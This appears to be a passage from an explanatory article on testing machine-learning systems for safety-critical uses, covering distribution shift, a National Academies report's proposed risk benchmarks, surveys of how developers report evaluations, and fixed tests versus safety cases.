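If testers have recorded 100,000 encounters and five kinds of encounter occurred only once, about 1 in 20,000 future encounters will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones, so it would not hold in a new city. It also doesn't show how many of the new kinds will be dangerous.

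### Why machine learning fits poorly with safety engineering

Safety engineers traditionally write down what each component must do and then verify that it does so. The National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, explain in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that this is difficult with machine learning because a learned component has training examples instead of a written specification. The examples cannot cover every input, so engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly between them. Mathematical proof is rarely an option, because it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. The National Academies also found that existing proof methods worked only on networks far smaller than those in current vision systems.

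Restricting a system to its operating conditions does not fully solve the problem, because recognising those conditions may require machine learning. A car restricted to clear weather needs a model to recognise fog, and if the model misses the fog, the car may keep driving. New kinds of object can also appear within the operating conditions. A detector may miss them because networks learn to represent only the features that their training required. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in some other feature, the network may represent it as familiar.

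Testers can withhold some known kinds of object from training and measure how many of those objects the detector catches. That figure applies to unforeseen objects only if they resemble the withheld ones, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment.

The report suggests that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where a failure would do more harm. A separate team should collect its own test data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are right.

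The National Academies also list ten gaps in research, including a shortage of public benchmarks for safety-critical uses. In the benchmarks they propose, a system's risk would have to stay below a tolerance T for every mix of scenarios in a given range U:

max over q in U of Σ_s q_s × e_s × h_s ≤ T

Here q_s is how often scenario s occurs, e_s is the error rate in it and h_s is the harm from an error. The left side is a worst-case risk, with harm as the loss. Suppose a car errs in 0.1% of ordinary situations, with a harm of 1, and in 2% of situations in construction zones, with a harm of 10. If construction zones make up 1% of situations, the risk is 0.003. If they make up 5%, it is 0.011. The car meets a tolerance of 0.005 in the first case, but to meet it in the second, its error rate in construction zones would have to fall to about 0.8%.

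This kind of benchmark can include only scenarios that somebody has listed, and the report acknowledges that a self-driving car's environment is much less predictable than a warehouse. Even a complete list of situations for a single car would have missed the overload of Waymo's remote staff during the blackout. In another of the ten gaps, the National Academies found few methods for evaluating a whole system in the place where it will operate, and hardly any research on how systems recover from unexpected conditions. They also ask whether anyone can set an upper bound in advance on the shift a system will encounter. Without such a bound, testers have no firm basis for choosing an uncertainty set.

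### What developers and researchers report

If developers choose their own tests, buyers and outside experts need to know which tests they chose. Surveys have found large gaps in what developers and researchers report, but some of their headline figures are easy to misread.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. Of these summaries, 37 reported evaluation at more than one site, four reported a single site, and 89 did not give the number of sites. The true share of devices tested at several sites could therefore have been anywhere from 28% to 97%. The survey also predates the many hundreds of AI devices that the FDA has authorised since 2020.

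A developer's confidential submission to the FDA can describe tests that the public summary omits. The agency's 2025 draft guidance includes an example public summary with a model card, a short structured description of a model. If developers adopted such cards and included the number of test sites, later surveys would be easier to interpret.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the flagship language models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. It looked for information on how much of the test data also appeared in the training data, without which outsiders can't tell whether a good score reflects memorised answers. Nine developers provided enough information. Four of them released their training data, and five published an analysis or described how they had filtered the data. The paper's text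 says 23 developers did not provide enough, but its table lists 21, which matches the total of 30.

The survey was easy to pass because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of the analyses. Most developers search for strings of text that appear in both the training and the test data, a method that misses translations and paraphrases. A developer that failed the survey may still have checked for overlap. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, failed because the published information gave too little detail about the method. The models are also at least two years old, so the count may not describe current practice.

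Researchers who propose new methods also choose their own tests. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 papers on uncertainty probes, small models that use a language model's internal values to predict whether its answer is reliable. Three of the papers included no out-of-distribution test. According to the survey's table, six of the others tested one type of shift and seven tested two, so nine of the 16 tested at most one type. The survey's text says that 54% of the 13 papers with such tests covered only one type, but that appears to be the share that covered two.

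This is a small survey of a narrow field, but experiments in the same paper show why testing one type of shift is not enough. Stacey and colleagues used a score on which 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. On short answers from the model Llama-3.1-8B, one method scored 0.58 when its training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.59 after training on a mixture of other datasets, but −0.14 after training on one other dataset for the same task. Testing only the mixture would have made the method look robust. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no trained probe, scored 0.57 in all three cases.

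A missing report is weak evidence that a developer didn't run a test if many developers who run the test don't report it. Suppose 60% of developers test at several sites. If 80% of those developers report it, 23% of the developers who don't report such testing still did it. If only 40% report it, the figure is 47%. If a regulator made reporting compulsory and enforced it, a missing report would be strong evidence that the developer had not run the test.

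### Fixed tests or a safety argument?

A regulator can prescribe tests and pass marks, or it can let developers argue that their own tests are sufficient. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the National Academies offer as an example, takes the second approach by using safety cases, which are structured arguments that support each claim about a system's safety with evidence and reasoning.

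Fixed tests make products easier to compare and stop developers from choosing the conditions in which their product does best. Voluntary agreement on common tests can be hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues proposed a shared procedure for measuring train-test overlap, and Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the procedure did not spread widely because developers had little incentive to be transparent.

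But a fixed test may stop measuring what it was designed to measure, as ImageNet-C did for models trained on web images. A single test may also not suit every site. The four health systems that evaluated Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases, so testing at one threshold would have misrepresented how well the model could perform at some of them.

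A safety case can address a particular hospital or city, combine several kinds of evidence and change when a new hazard appears. Its main weakness is that the developer selects the evidence. Before the blackout, Waymo could have argued that its confirmation procedure was safe because it had worked in smaller outages. To see the flaw, a reviewer would have needed to ask how many requests the remote staff could handle. Reviewers therefore need expertise, access to data and preferably the power to run their own tests.

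Regulators can also standardise reporting without prescribing the tests. They could require every developer to publish the number of test sites, the conditions it tested and left out, the number of cases in each condition and the threshold it chose beforehand. Developers should already have this information, so publishing it would take little work. A hospital could use it to judge how closely the test conditions match its own patients and equipment.

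A fixed limit on the failure rate is most useful when developers can realistically test whether a system meets it. For many products, they can test for a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses. If the limit is one failure in 100 million hours, their evidence before release has to come largely from simulation and from arguments about how the system works.
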